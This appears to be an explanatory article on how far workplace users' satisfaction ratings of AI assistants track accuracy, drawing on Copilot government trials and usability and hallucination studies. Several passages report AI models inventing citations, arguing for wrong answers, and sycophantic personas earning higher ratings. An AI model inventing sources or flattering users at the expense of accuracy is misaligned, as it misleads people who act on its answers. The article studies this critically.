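# When workplace users rate an AI assistant highly but its answers are wrong

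## What satisfaction ratings and accuracy tests measure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, summarise documents and draft text for people at work. They run on large language models, which write fluently whether or not the content is correct. An organisation that pays for an assistant wants to know how well it works, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask the staff who use it.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise a forty-page supplier contract. The summary arrives in ten seconds and reads well, but it gives the notice period as 30 days instead of the 90 in the contract. The manager has no reason to open the contract again and clicks the thumbs-up.

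The manager's thumbs-up is honest, because they wanted a readable summary quickly and got one. But the summary gives the wrong notice period, and the organisation's dashboard will count it as a success. Researchers have to measure how often this happens and how far ratings follow correctness in general, which requires some care about what each number represents.

### What workplaces collect

The simplest measure is the satisfaction rating, a user's score for an answer or for a whole product. It is usually a thumbs up or down in a chat window and a score from 1 to 5 in a survey. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (Loop, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAP, a business-software company, asks users of its applications how satisfied they are overall, whether the application does what it needs to do, and whether it is easy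 to use. The second question comes closest to asking about correctness, but the answer is still the user's opinion.

The Net Promoter Score is based on how likely users say they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product to a colleague. People who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters" and people who answer 0 to 6 are "detractors". The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. If ten employees answer 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3, four are promoters and three are detractors, so the score is 40 minus 30, or +10. In a team this small, changing the one answer of 6 to a 7 would double the score to +20.

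Organisations also log usage (how many people open the assistant and how often) and ask about perceived helpfulness (how much users believe it helped them). They often ask users to estimate the time saved, as the UK's Department for Business and Trade did when it piloted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software.

GitLab's *UX Quality Metrics Framework*, a handbook page from a software company, separates behavioural measures (what users do) from attitudinal ones (what they think and feel). Usage is behavioural, but people may use a tool heavily because their manager expects it or because they have not noticed its mistakes. Self-reported time saved is attitudinal, even though it is given in minutes, because users have to guess how long the task would have taken without the tool. They are also unlikely to subtract the time a colleague later spends fixing an error.

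### What counts as correct

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct when checked against ground truth. Ground truth is a standard of correctness that does not depend on the user's impression, such as a verified answer, a passed test, or a later outcome. It is much easier to obtain for some tasks than for others.

A calculator is enough to check a sum, but a legal citation needs at least two checks, because the case must exist and must support the point. A model can invent a case, which is one form of hallucination (false or invented content that a model presents as fact). It can also cite a real case for something the court never held, and a checker who only confirms that the case exists will miss that error.

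Summaries are harder to check for accuracy. The checker has to compare every statement with the source and also look for omissions, since a summary can be entirely true and still leave out the most important clause. Careful checkers may disagree about which omissions matter. In a draft email, the names, dates and promises can be checked for accuracy. Much of the rest, including the opening line, mainly needs to please the sender, so a satisfaction rating is a reasonable measure of its quality.

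Accuracy also depends on what the tester counts. A summary with one false statement out of twenty is 95% accurate if the tester counts statements, but wrong if the tester counts whole summaries. Refusals, where the assistant declines to answer, for instance because it lacks the information, can also change the figure. If an assistant gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its accuracy is 60% over all the questions and 86% over the ones it attempted. Both figures are legitimate, so a buyer comparing two products needs to know which one each seller is quoting.

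Checking answers for accuracy takes time and someone who knows the subject, while a user can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a second. This is probably much of the reason dashboards tend to show ratings rather than accuracy.

### Why people are satisfied with wrong answers

A wrong output can get a good rating for at least four reasons, some of which should worry an organisation more than others.

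Users may rate a wrong answer highly because they did not notice the error, as happened with the contract. This happens with ordinary software too. Sauro, in *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, analyzed 19,576 task attempts from usability tests, in which researchers watch people try to get something done with a product. Users failed 5,594 of the attempts and gave the highest possible satisfaction score after 14% of those failures. Sauro thinks a major factor is that people did not always know they had failed. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since about 17% of attempts with a top score were failures, compared with 29% of all attempts. With an AI assistant, ratings depend heavily on the detection rate, the share of its errors that users notice. An assistant can also argue for its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*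 (2026), people agreed 29% of the time when an assistant argued for an incorrect answer.

Sometimes the user notices an error and doesn't much mind. A draft letter with the wrong date takes five seconds to correct and may have saved twenty minutes of typing. The letter was inaccurate but useful, so a good rating is fair. Such errors are harmless as long as the user reads closely enough to catch them all.

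Other ratings are about speed or manner. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had a language model estimate customers' satisfaction from transcripts of support conversations at a consumer-goods company, then read the cases where the estimate was far from the customer's own rating. In 44 of these, the customer was much happier than the model had estimated, and 29 of those 44 conversations had left the problem unsolved. One customer whose delivery was missing a large bag of the product gave the assistant five out of five, although it could only take down the details. These customers knew they had no solution yet and were rating how the assistant had treated them.

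An assistant's manner can also lower its score. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an "objective" AI persona an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also rated it as less respectful. The objective persona scored below two sycophantic ones as well. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

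A rating of a whole product averages over the tasks it does well and the tasks it does badly. Someone whose assistant has written forty decent emails and two broken spreadsheet formulas may reasonably give it four out of five. Loop and colleagues found this averaging in SAP's surveys. Among users whose written comment about an application was negative, 22% were still satisfied or very satisfied with it. For SAP's tutorials, 47% of the people who left a negative comment were promoters. Loop and colleagues interpret this to mean that one bad experience rarely destroys a good impression, but people mention it in the hope that someone will fix it. A product can therefore keep a high score while failing badly at one kind of task, and a buyer can't tell from the score which kind it is.

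### Correlation across answers and across products

Researchers usually express the link between satisfaction and accuracy as a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1, they rise together exactly along a straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, use a common rule of thumb in which 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so even a "large" correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

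The correlation between user ratings and accuracy can be very different across single answers than across whole products. Take two invented assistants, A and B. A answers 90% of questions correctly and B answers 70%. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, whichever assistant they are using. Across single answers, the correlation between being correct and getting a thumbs-up is only about 0.1, so one rating is almost worthless as evidence that an answer is correct. Yet over many thousands of answers, A gets 79% thumbs-up and B gets 77%, so the more accurate assistant is rated higher. With a dozen more assistants and the same users, the correlation across products would be close to perfect, because averaging cancels the random variation in individual ratings.

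If B were made friendlier, by enough to add five percentage points to its thumbs-up rate on right and wrong answers alike, its overall rate would rise to 82% and overtake A's. Within each assistant, correct answers would still be rated slightly higher than wrong ones. Collecting more ratings would not remove the effect of B's friendliness, because averaging cancels only random variation and the friendliness raises ratings across all of B's users.

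A weak correlation across answers is therefore compatible with a good ranking of products, and also with a bad one.

### Satisfaction and performance before chatbots

Researchers in human-computer interaction were debating whether user satisfaction reflects task performance long before chatbots. Their field's standard definition of usability, ISO 9241-11, has three parts: effectiveness (whether people get the task right), efficiency (how fast they do it) and satisfaction. If the three were closely correlated, a designer could measure only the easiest one.

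Nielsen and Levy's 1994 review covered 57 studies and found that in about three quarters of the cases, users preferred the interface with which they performed better. In a 2001 column reproduced on downes.ca, Nielsen reported a correlation of 0.44 between measured performance and stated preference across 113 comparisons between pairs of interfaces. Pittas (2002), in the mailing-list post *"Usability Must Die"?*, quotes the review's conclusion that a designer who chooses on users' opinions alone has "a reasonably large chance of success". The review also warned of "many cases in which users prefer systems that are measurably worse for them".

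For their meta-analysis, Hornbæk and Law obtained the raw data from 73 studies and calculated the correlations themselves. Across the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation between the two was small, at 0.164 ± 0.062, which corresponds to under 3% of the variation. Still, 86% of the studies showed a positive correlation. In a subset of studies that recorded which interface people preferred, error rates were about 13% on the preferred interfaces and 18% on the others.

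Averaging probably explains part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.164. Nielsen and Levy compared whole designs, while Hornbæk and Law used the least averaged data they had, often one person's results on one interface. In data from 90 usability tests, Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found a correlation of -0.34 between satisfaction and errors across individual attempts at tasks (negative because more errors went with less satisfaction). The correlation was -0.61 when they first averaged everyone's results for each task. They averaged results for each task rather than each product, but individual noise cancels in the same way.

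How closely satisfaction ratings track errors also depends on when users give them. Sauro and Lewis found an average correlation with errors of -0.44 when users gave a rating straight after each task, and -0.16 when they gave a single rating at the end of the whole test. They suspect that a rating at the end also reflects things like the brand and past experience with the product. A quarterly staff survey about an AI assistant is much more like the rating at the end.

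The stronger correlations may not apply to AI, for another reason. Hornbæk and Law distinguish errors made along the way, such as clicking the wrong menu, from errors in the finished result. People notice errors along the way because they have to back up and try again. Sauro and Lewis, whose data came mostly from tasks like filing an expense report, note that participants may be unaware of errors in the result, which would weaken any link with satisfaction. A chatbot's wrong answer is an error in the result. In the six studies where Hornbæk and Law could compare how well people thought they had done with how well they had actually done, the average correlation was 0.22, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

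Ratings should be a better guide to accuracy when users can easily see the result. A post on the UK government's user research blog, *why we care more about effectiveness than efficiency or satisfaction* (2017), argues that for most government services, people's feelings depend very closely on whether they get the right outcome. This is plausible for a licence application, where the licence either arrives or doesn't. Users of the contract summary see no such clear result, at least until someone tries to give notice.

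### What goes into a satisfaction score

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared features of AI responses with the qualities people perceived in them. People saw longer responses as more factual, but a measure of information density had almost no relation to perceived factuality. They saw responses with lists and headings as more helpful, and responses with refusal language as less helpful. The effects are small, but users rate an assistant lower when it declines to guess, and may rate it higher when it pads its answers.

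Users' satisfaction ratings also reflect much that an outsider cannot see. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three people read transcripts of conversations with assistants that guide users through recipes and home repairs, and rated each conversation from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.70 but with the users' own ratings at only 0.24.

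A transcript doesn't show the user's history with other AI tools. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people who use AI chat products. Those whose first AI tool was ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come to it from another tool gave it 2.82. Both groups were rating the same product, yet the gap between them was far larger than the 0.02 points separating the survey's three best-rated assistants. The sample came largely from online technology forums, so the exact gap may not carry over to an office.

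Satisfaction ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. At the company that Hong and Potteiger studied, only 6% of support conversations ended with a rating. Their language model estimated average satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5 in the rated conversations and 2.91 in the rest. The size of that gap is uncertain because they could check the model's estimates only for customers who had left a rating.

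## What government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot found

In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Department for Business and Trade let 1,000 of its staff try Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. The department asked them how satisfied they were. It also gave 11 people short tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had a researcher mark the results without knowing who had used it.

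Three larger trials, two in Britain and one in Australia, relied on what staff reported. The department's pilot is therefore the best source for comparing satisfaction with accuracy, though 11 people are too few for firm conclusions.

### What users wrote in their diaries

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its Copilot licences to volunteers and about 30% to a random sample of staff. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November. They listed each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, and how satisfied they were. On a final sheet, they answered questions about the pilot as a whole. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 uses of Copilot.

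Overall, 72% of these people were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot and under 1% were dissatisfied. Another 19% left the question blank, so about 89% of those who gave a rating were satisfied. Copilot's Net Promoter Score was 31, based on 244 answers, with 49% promoters and 18% detractors. The department calls this a good score.

The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers, who might be expected to rate Copilot more highly, and colleagues who received it at random. This is only partly reassuring, because just 18% of the diaries, or about 54, came from the random group, which returned them at roughly half the volunteers' rate. People who gave up on Copilot early had little reason to fill in three spreadsheets about it, so the diaries may underrepresent them.

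Users were satisfied with 54% of their uses of Copilot for slides and 57% for scheduling, but with at least 74% for every other kind of task, including data analysis.

The department was unusually careful in estimating time savings. If users threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, it counted that time as lost. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on slides from 0.8 hours to nothing. The correction covers bad outputs that users rejected, but it still counts time as saved when a user accepted a wrong output.

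### What the marked tasks showed

The department knew that enthusiasts might exaggerate in their diaries, so in February and March 2025 two of its researchers watched 11 people work. Six of them, three with Copilot and three without, analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide. The other five, three with Copilot and two without, summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email about them to senior colleagues.

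The two researchers marked the work from each other's sessions blind, without knowing who or what had produced it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy meant answering the questions correctly. A separate quality mark covered formatting, tone and presentation.

| Task | Diary uses with satisfied users | Average time saved per task in the diaries | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without |
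|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | at least 74% | 0.6 hours | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Slides | 54% | none | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summarising reports | at least 74% | 0.8 hours | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing emails | at least 74% | 0.2 hours | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

For three of the four tasks, users' satisfaction matched the quality of the work. Users were mostly happy with Copilot's summaries and emails, and in the observed sessions people with Copilot did these tasks at least as accurately as people without it. Their summaries were much better and took less than a third of the time. Users were least happy with slides, and the slides made with Copilot were poor. They were also quick to make, so anyone judging Copilot by time saved would have counted them as a success.

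Data analysis is the exception. Diary keepers were satisfied with at least 74% of their uses of Copilot for this task and thought it saved them more than half an hour each time. In the observed sessions, people with Copilot produced less accurate analyses and took four and a half minutes longer than people without it.

Hidden errors may explain some of this, since a wrong total in a spreadsheet looks just like a right one. They can't explain all of it, because the Excel work also got low marks for quality (1.5 with Copilot, 2.7 without), and bad formatting is easy to see. Diary keepers also chose their own tasks and could avoid the ones Copilot did badly, whereas the researchers gave everyone in the sessions the same dataset. The department didn't compare users' ratings with researchers' marks for the same work, so it can't tell how many satisfied users had wrong analyses.

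The bigger problem is that each comparison rests on five or six people, and perhaps fewer. Three whole-number marks cannot average 1.5, so the researcher either gave half marks or left one person's work out.

The slide result is the hardest to explain by chance. An average of 5 means every marked slide made without Copilot got the top score, and an average of 1.5 means no slide made with Copilot got more than 2.5. If Copilot made no difference and the scores depended only on skill, the three people with Copilot would still get the three lowest scores one time in twenty. The Excel gap is much weaker evidence. Marks of 5, 2 and 1 average 2.7, so one strong analyst in the group without Copilot would be enough to produce it. Both results also come from the same six people, so chance differences in skill between the groups could have affected both.

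The department warns readers to treat the observed tasks with caution and only as a supplement to the diaries. Yet its conclusion says the sessions showed "similar trends" to the diaries, which suggests that bias had little effect on the reported time savings. But its own findings describe the results for Excel and slides, two of the four tasks, as conflicting with the diaries. The sessions were too small to confirm or refute the diaries.

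### Why "none seen" does not mean none occurred

When the department asked people whether they had "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure. Another 22% did not answer, and 3% had not used the tool.

The 43% who answered no may include users who accepted a false statement from Copilot as true. The responses depend on both how often Copilot hallucinated and how often users noticed, and the department did not measure either separately.

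Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user during the pilot. As a hypothetical example, suppose each action produces one output, 2% of outputs contain a hallucination, and users notice a quarter of the hallucinations. About 77% of users would receive at least one hallucination, but 70% would notice none. If only 0.5% of outputs contained a hallucination and users noticed every one, 70% would again notice none. The survey results would be identical, although the first assistant would make four times as many errors and three-quarters of them would stay in people's work.

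Copilot users may have missed some of its hallucinations. In interviews, most people said they regularly checked its outputs, but some admitted that they didn't check every one, or read less thoroughly when they weren't going to share the result. Some also worried that they might not recognise a hallucination. Other users were likely to see few hallucinations because of how they used Copilot, such as those who only asked it to improve the tone of an email they had already written.

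A "yes" is also hard to interpret. It could mean one false statement in three months or several a day, and a user may occasionally mistake a correct statement for a false one.

The department concludes from the diaries and interviews that Copilot's outputs are "mostly accurate". That may well be true, but the conclusion is based on users' opinions. To find out, someone has to audit a sample of outputs that includes ones nobody complained about.

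### Three larger trials that relied on self-reports

The pilot was part of a much bigger experiment, which the Government Digital Service describes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). It involved 20,000 staff at 12 public bodies, including the Department for Business and Trade. Another of the 12, the Department for Work and Pensions, ran a longer evaluation and published it in January 2026 as *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. Australia had already held a trial across its government in the first half of 2024, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) summarises in *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

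| Trial | Licences | Main evidence | Comparison group | What the evaluators checked independently of users' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 diaries | A few colleagues, for set tasks and interviews | Accuracy, quality and speed for 11 people; usage |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | 7,115 survey responses | None | Usage |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 1,716 survey responses | 2,535 staff without licences | Nothing |
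| Digital Transformation Agency | about 5,765 | Three surveys, the last with 831 responses | None | Nothing |

The cross-government trial produced the best-known figure, an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service asked users to choose a range for the time they saved each day, then used the midpoint of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so users could not report that Copilot had slowed them down.

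Two British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot produced different results, probably in part because only one counted lost time. The Government Digital Service reports savings of 19 minutes on presentations and 9 minutes on scheduling. The Department for Business and Trade, which counted lost time, found no saving on presentations and a loss of more than half an hour on each scheduling task. It also warns that departments used different methods and that their results are not comparable.

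The Government Digital Service wanted to learn whether AI tools improve the quality of work as well as save time. For evidence on quality, it relied on what users reported and did not assess their work to check whether they were right. Users gave Copilot an average of 7.7 out of 10 for satisfaction. Some said their work had improved, and some worried that Copilot generated incorrect information.

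The Department for Work and Pensions' trial was better designed in one respect, because it also surveyed staff without licences, matched to the users by grade and business area. It asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks, so users didn't have to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the evaluators estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

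Even so, the estimate is fragile. Licences went to people who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, and who were far more interested in AI than the comparison group. When the evaluators adjusted for that interest, the estimated saving rose from 11 minutes to 19. They had no survey from before the trial, so they asked users to recall how interested they had been. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) planned to avoid this problem in its trial of Redbox, its in-house assistant, by surveying staff before and after they got access.

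The 19 minutes is also an average over the eight tasks. The estimates for the separate tasks add up to about 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users thought they saved more than an hour. Either people reported their time very loosely or the two groups still differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Allocating licences at random would have dealt with the second possibility.

The comparison group is much less helpful for judging quality. The evaluators state that "Quality of work improved", but they had asked people to rate their satisfaction with the quality of their own work. Users scored 0.49 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale. A briefing that reads better but contains a wrong figure could raise that score, however many people the evaluators surveyed.

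The Department for Work and Pensions asked users directly about accuracy, and 85% rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. This is still a satisfaction rating, but it deserves more weight than most because people who attended a meeting can compare the notes with their own memory. Interviewees said their confidence came from knowing the material. Memory is less useful for spotting omissions, though, and people who read the notes because they missed the meeting can't check them this way.

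In the Australian trial, 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot and 61% agreed that it had improved the quality of their work. The evaluators concluded that inaccuracy had reduced the productivity gains because people had to check and edit Copilot's output. Up to 7% of participants said that Copilot added time to a task. This evidence covers only the errors that users caught, since they spent no time editing the ones they missed.

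The Australian evaluators also asked managers, whose answers could in principle provide a check on users' enthusiasm. About 65% of managers said their teams had become more productive. But 61% could not confidently identify which outputs Copilot had helped to produce, which makes it hard for them to judge whether those outputs are better or worse.

*Appendix B* of the Digital Transformation Agency's evaluation gives another reason to be cautious about the ratings. The evaluators think participants probably viewed Copilot more favourably than the rest of the public service did. Among survey respondents, 73% were already optimistic about Copilot before the trial, and 77% were optimistic by the end.

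Australia's Treasury ran its own 14-week trial with 218 staff, and the Australian Centre for Evaluation (2025) surveyed them and their managers. TechFinitive reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government* that before the trial, 75% of staff expected Copilot to be useful for at least some of their tasks and only 6% expected little or no use. Afterwards, 59% found little or no use for it. People in these trials were evidently willing to rate a tool poorly when it disappointed them, but the harder case is when a tool gives them wrong answers and they are still satisfied with it.

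### What users said about Excel

The self-reports support the 11-person test on Copilot's weakness in Excel. The Australian evaluators found that poor Excel functionality limited its use. At the Department for Work and Pensions, interviewees said that Copilot struggled with complex datasets, charts and formatting, and one who spent much of the day in Excel didn't consider it a real addition to the program. In the cross-government trial, Copilot use peaked at 23% of licence holders in Excel and 71% in Teams, although some of that gap may reflect how often people use each program.

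Users had noticed the problem, but their overall ratings hardly reflected it. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 95% of users were very or somewhat satisfied with Copilot's performance. Most of them used it for meeting notes, searches and summaries, so a weakness in Excel barely affected their overall ratings. An organisation deciding whether to trust Copilot with its budget would have learned more from the 19 interviews than from the 1,716 survey responses.

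This may also help explain why the data analysts in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries were satisfied. People who found Copilot useless in Excel probably stopped using it there, so they recorded no data analysis with it that they could rate poorly.

These findings don't establish how accurate Copilot is in Excel today. Microsoft released 60 updates during the Australian trial alone, and the observed sessions in Britain took place in early 2025, so an organisation that wants a current figure would have to repeat the test.

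### Which results reached the public

The Department for Business and Trade published its accuracy scores in the full evaluation, but Thomas and Woolgar (2025) left them out of their summary on the department's blog, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*. They list accuracy as one of the trial's four aims, alongside use, time savings and satisfaction. Their key findings begin with the 72% satisfaction rate, followed by time savings and the tasks users liked best, and they do not mention hallucinations.

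The summary leaves one of its four questions unanswered because it omits the scores based on 11 people, and the department had no stronger evidence on accuracy. There is a decent argument for omitting scores from so few people, but a manager at another organisation who reads only the blog post will learn that users were satisfied with Copilot for most tasks and won't learn about the Excel results.

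Microsoft, which sells Copilot, cites the cross-government trial as evidence that "AI can deliver measurable ROI, fast" (return on investment). It equates the time savings to giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back every year, which matches 13 working days for each of the 20,000 licence holders. But the 13 days come from the 7,115 survey respondents' own estimates of the time they saved, and about a fifth of licence holders were not active users.

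*NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rollout that followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes a day.

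## Studies that compare satisfaction and correctness answer by answer

In the government trials, nobody checked the answers that Copilot users rated. A few other studies, most from 2026, measured satisfaction and correctness on the same answers. Their results range from no relationship between the two to a moderate one.

That range is partly due to differences in how the studies judged correctness. Researchers looked up citations, wrote false answers on purpose, asked a language model or inspected a database, and a weak correlation means something different in each case.

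### Doctors and invented citations

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five doctors at a hospital in southern Israel for treatment dilemmas from their own practice. Each doctor brought ten that would normally have required them to consult the medical literature.

For the first 25 dilemmas, the doctors questioned three AI tools themselves and knew which tool they were using. The tools were GPT-4o and o1, two general models from OpenAI, and OpenEvidence, a product built for medicine. For each of the other 25, researchers collected the three tools' answers and wrote a fourth after searching the literature without AI. They gave all four answers a similar layout, length and style so that the doctors could not tell which one a person had written.

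The doctors scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight statements, such as that it was reliable, relevant or clear. A researcher who had not seen those scores then checked whether each cited source existed and was relevant to the case.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues found "weak and inconsistent" correlations between the doctors' satisfaction with the AI answers and the quality of the citations. About 65% of o1's citations did not exist, or roughly six of the nine or so in an average answer, yet the researchers saw no effect on satisfaction. All of OpenEvidence's citations existed, but the doctors were no more satisfied with it.

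Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that this reflects automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. A simpler explanation may be that an invented citation looks exactly like a real one until someone searches for it, and a busy doctor who has just read a sensible answer may not search. In that case, the ratings would have reflected the doctors' honest judgment of everything except the citations.

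The study doesn't show whether the doctors were satisfied with bad medical advice. It used citations as a stand-in for clinical validity, because the hospital's ethics board did not allow anyone to treat patients on the basis of the answers. But a recommendation can be sound or poor whether or not the cited paper exists. Unlike head-to-head tests that grade clinical assistants against known answers, this study can't show which tool gave the best advice.

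The study was also small, with only 25 ratings per tool in each half. The researchers calculated that 25 pairs of ratings would reliably reveal a difference of about half a point, assuming that ratings typically vary by a point. The doctors may therefore have marked o1 down slightly without the study detecting it. Several authors worked for the study's sponsor, but a researcher who took no part in collecting the data did the analysis without knowing where each answer came from.

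However, when the doctors did not know who had written each answer, they scored the human answers significantly higher than the AI answers on three of the eight statements: reliability, new information and clarity. The human answers also had the best citations, all of them real. Chance alone would usually produce fewer than three significant results out of eight, but the eight scores are probably related, and the difference in the overall score was not significant. The doctors may have been responding to real differences in quality, even if they weren't checking references.

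### Correct answers, hallucinations and refusals

The doctors could have discovered an invented citation only by looking it up. Errors in general knowledge are easier to catch, because readers can compare the answer with what they already know. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 adults in the United States, recruited through an online panel. Each person read 18 questions with an AI's replies and rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of every reply that contained an answer.

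The researchers knew which answers were correct because they had deliberately produced the wrong ones. They took questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct two-sentence answer to each. Then they told the models to change important information while keeping the answer believable. One question was whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf. The correct answer was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the hallucinated version was that lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

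Some participants saw only answers, half correct and half hallucinated. Others also saw refusals, which made up either two or four of the 18 replies. A refusal was a single sentence stating that the AI could not answer. Half of the people who saw refusals also saw a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

| Reply | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 3.75 |
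| Hallucination | about 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, two in 18 replies | 1.91 |
| Refusal with a reason, four in 18 replies | 1.41 |
| Refusal without a reason, two in 18 replies | 1.23 |
| Refusal without a reason, four in 18 replies | 1.24 |

Correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than hallucinations, so the ratings did carry information about accuracy. Nahar and colleagues don't express this gap as a correlation, but we can estimate one. If individual ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 1 to 1.4 points, the gap would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3, a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb.

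Participants were much less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, even though they rated the hallucinations 0.82 points less accurate than the correct answers. Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but when there were four refusals, the improvement was small enough to be chance.

These differences create a trade-off for anyone who uses ratings to improve an assistant. Among people who saw two unexplained refusals, replacing a hallucination with a correct answer raised ratings by 0.77 points, while replacing one with a refusal lowered them by 1.76. The assistant would have to correct more than two wrong answers to make up for one refusal. When refusals came with a reason, one refusal lowered ratings by about as much as 1.4 corrections raised them.

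Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer, even one they consider less accurate. Their averages don't quite establish this, because they mix people who spotted a hallucination with people who believed it. If participants believed 70% of the hallucinations and scored them the same as correct answers, but spotted the other 30% and scored them as low as an unexplained refusal, hallucinations would still average about 3.0. They would then outscore unexplained refusals only because most of them went unnoticed, not because people preferred a known error to a refusal.

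The answers to one question at the end of the session fit this reading. Participants rated whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none, and the average was 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral. But people don't always know their own preferences, so both explanations may be partly right.

Refusals hardly lowered people's opinions of the assistant as a whole. At the end, participants scored it on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful. Those who had seen refusals scored it about the same as those who had not, except that people who strongly dislike uncertainty scored the version that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations. All versions of the assistant gave as many hallucinations as correct answers, so the study can't show whether a more accurate one would have scored higher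 overall.

None of this research involved professionals at work. Nobody had to act on an answer or explain a mistake to a colleague, and the refused questions were general ones that a good assistant should be able to answer. An accountant might be more patient with an assistant that declined to guess at an obscure tax rule.

The 0.75-point gap may also be larger than it would be in an office. Participants were told in the instructions that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI text, and they rated accuracy alongside satisfaction. Thinking about whether an answer is true is likely to affect how satisfied someone is with it, and few people at work will have done that before clicking a thumbs-up.

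### Ratings of AI search summaries

Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the ordinary results, so researchers can collect ratings from people who wanted the answer for their own purposes. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,589 ratings from users of a commercial search engine, who answered a pop-up question under the summary, and 554 from 31 people doing assigned search tasks in a laboratory. Both groups rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

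The researchers wanted to predict those scores. As a baseline, they scored the summaries' quality with several automated tools that use language models, and calculated how closely each tool's scores correlated with users' satisfaction. For the commercial search engine, they did this on 1,318 searches set aside for testing.

| What the automated tools scored | Correlation with satisfaction, laboratory | Correlation with satisfaction, commercial search engine |
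|---|---|---|
| Whether the sources support the summary | 0.04 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Whether the summary addresses the question | 0.12 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.32 |

Users were somewhat more satisfied when the summary addressed their question, but whether the sources supported the summary made almost no difference to how satisfied they were. This is roughly what we would expect if people rate what they can see, since they can tell immediately when a summary misses the point but have to read the sources to check whether they support it.

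Wang and colleagues didn't verify whether the summaries were true, so their results are weaker evidence about accuracy than they may appear. A summary can be faithful to a source that is wrong. The automated tools also make errors, which weaken the measured correlation between satisfaction and correctness. For example, if a tool's scores correlated with verified correctness at 0.5 and its errors were unrelated to satisfaction, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

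Another of the tools had a language model read the search query and the summary and score "correctness" directly. Its correctness scores correlated with satisfaction at 0.29 on the commercial search engine and at 0.07 in the laboratory. On the search engine, its scores for clarity and coherence both correlated with satisfaction at 0.26, so all three scores may reflect a general good impression of the summary.

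Still, users' ratings reflected something about their experience, though it had little to do with whether the sources backed up the summary. When Wang and colleagues added data on users' behavior, such as which results they clicked and whether they searched again, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.41 in the laboratory and 0.46 on the commercial search engine.

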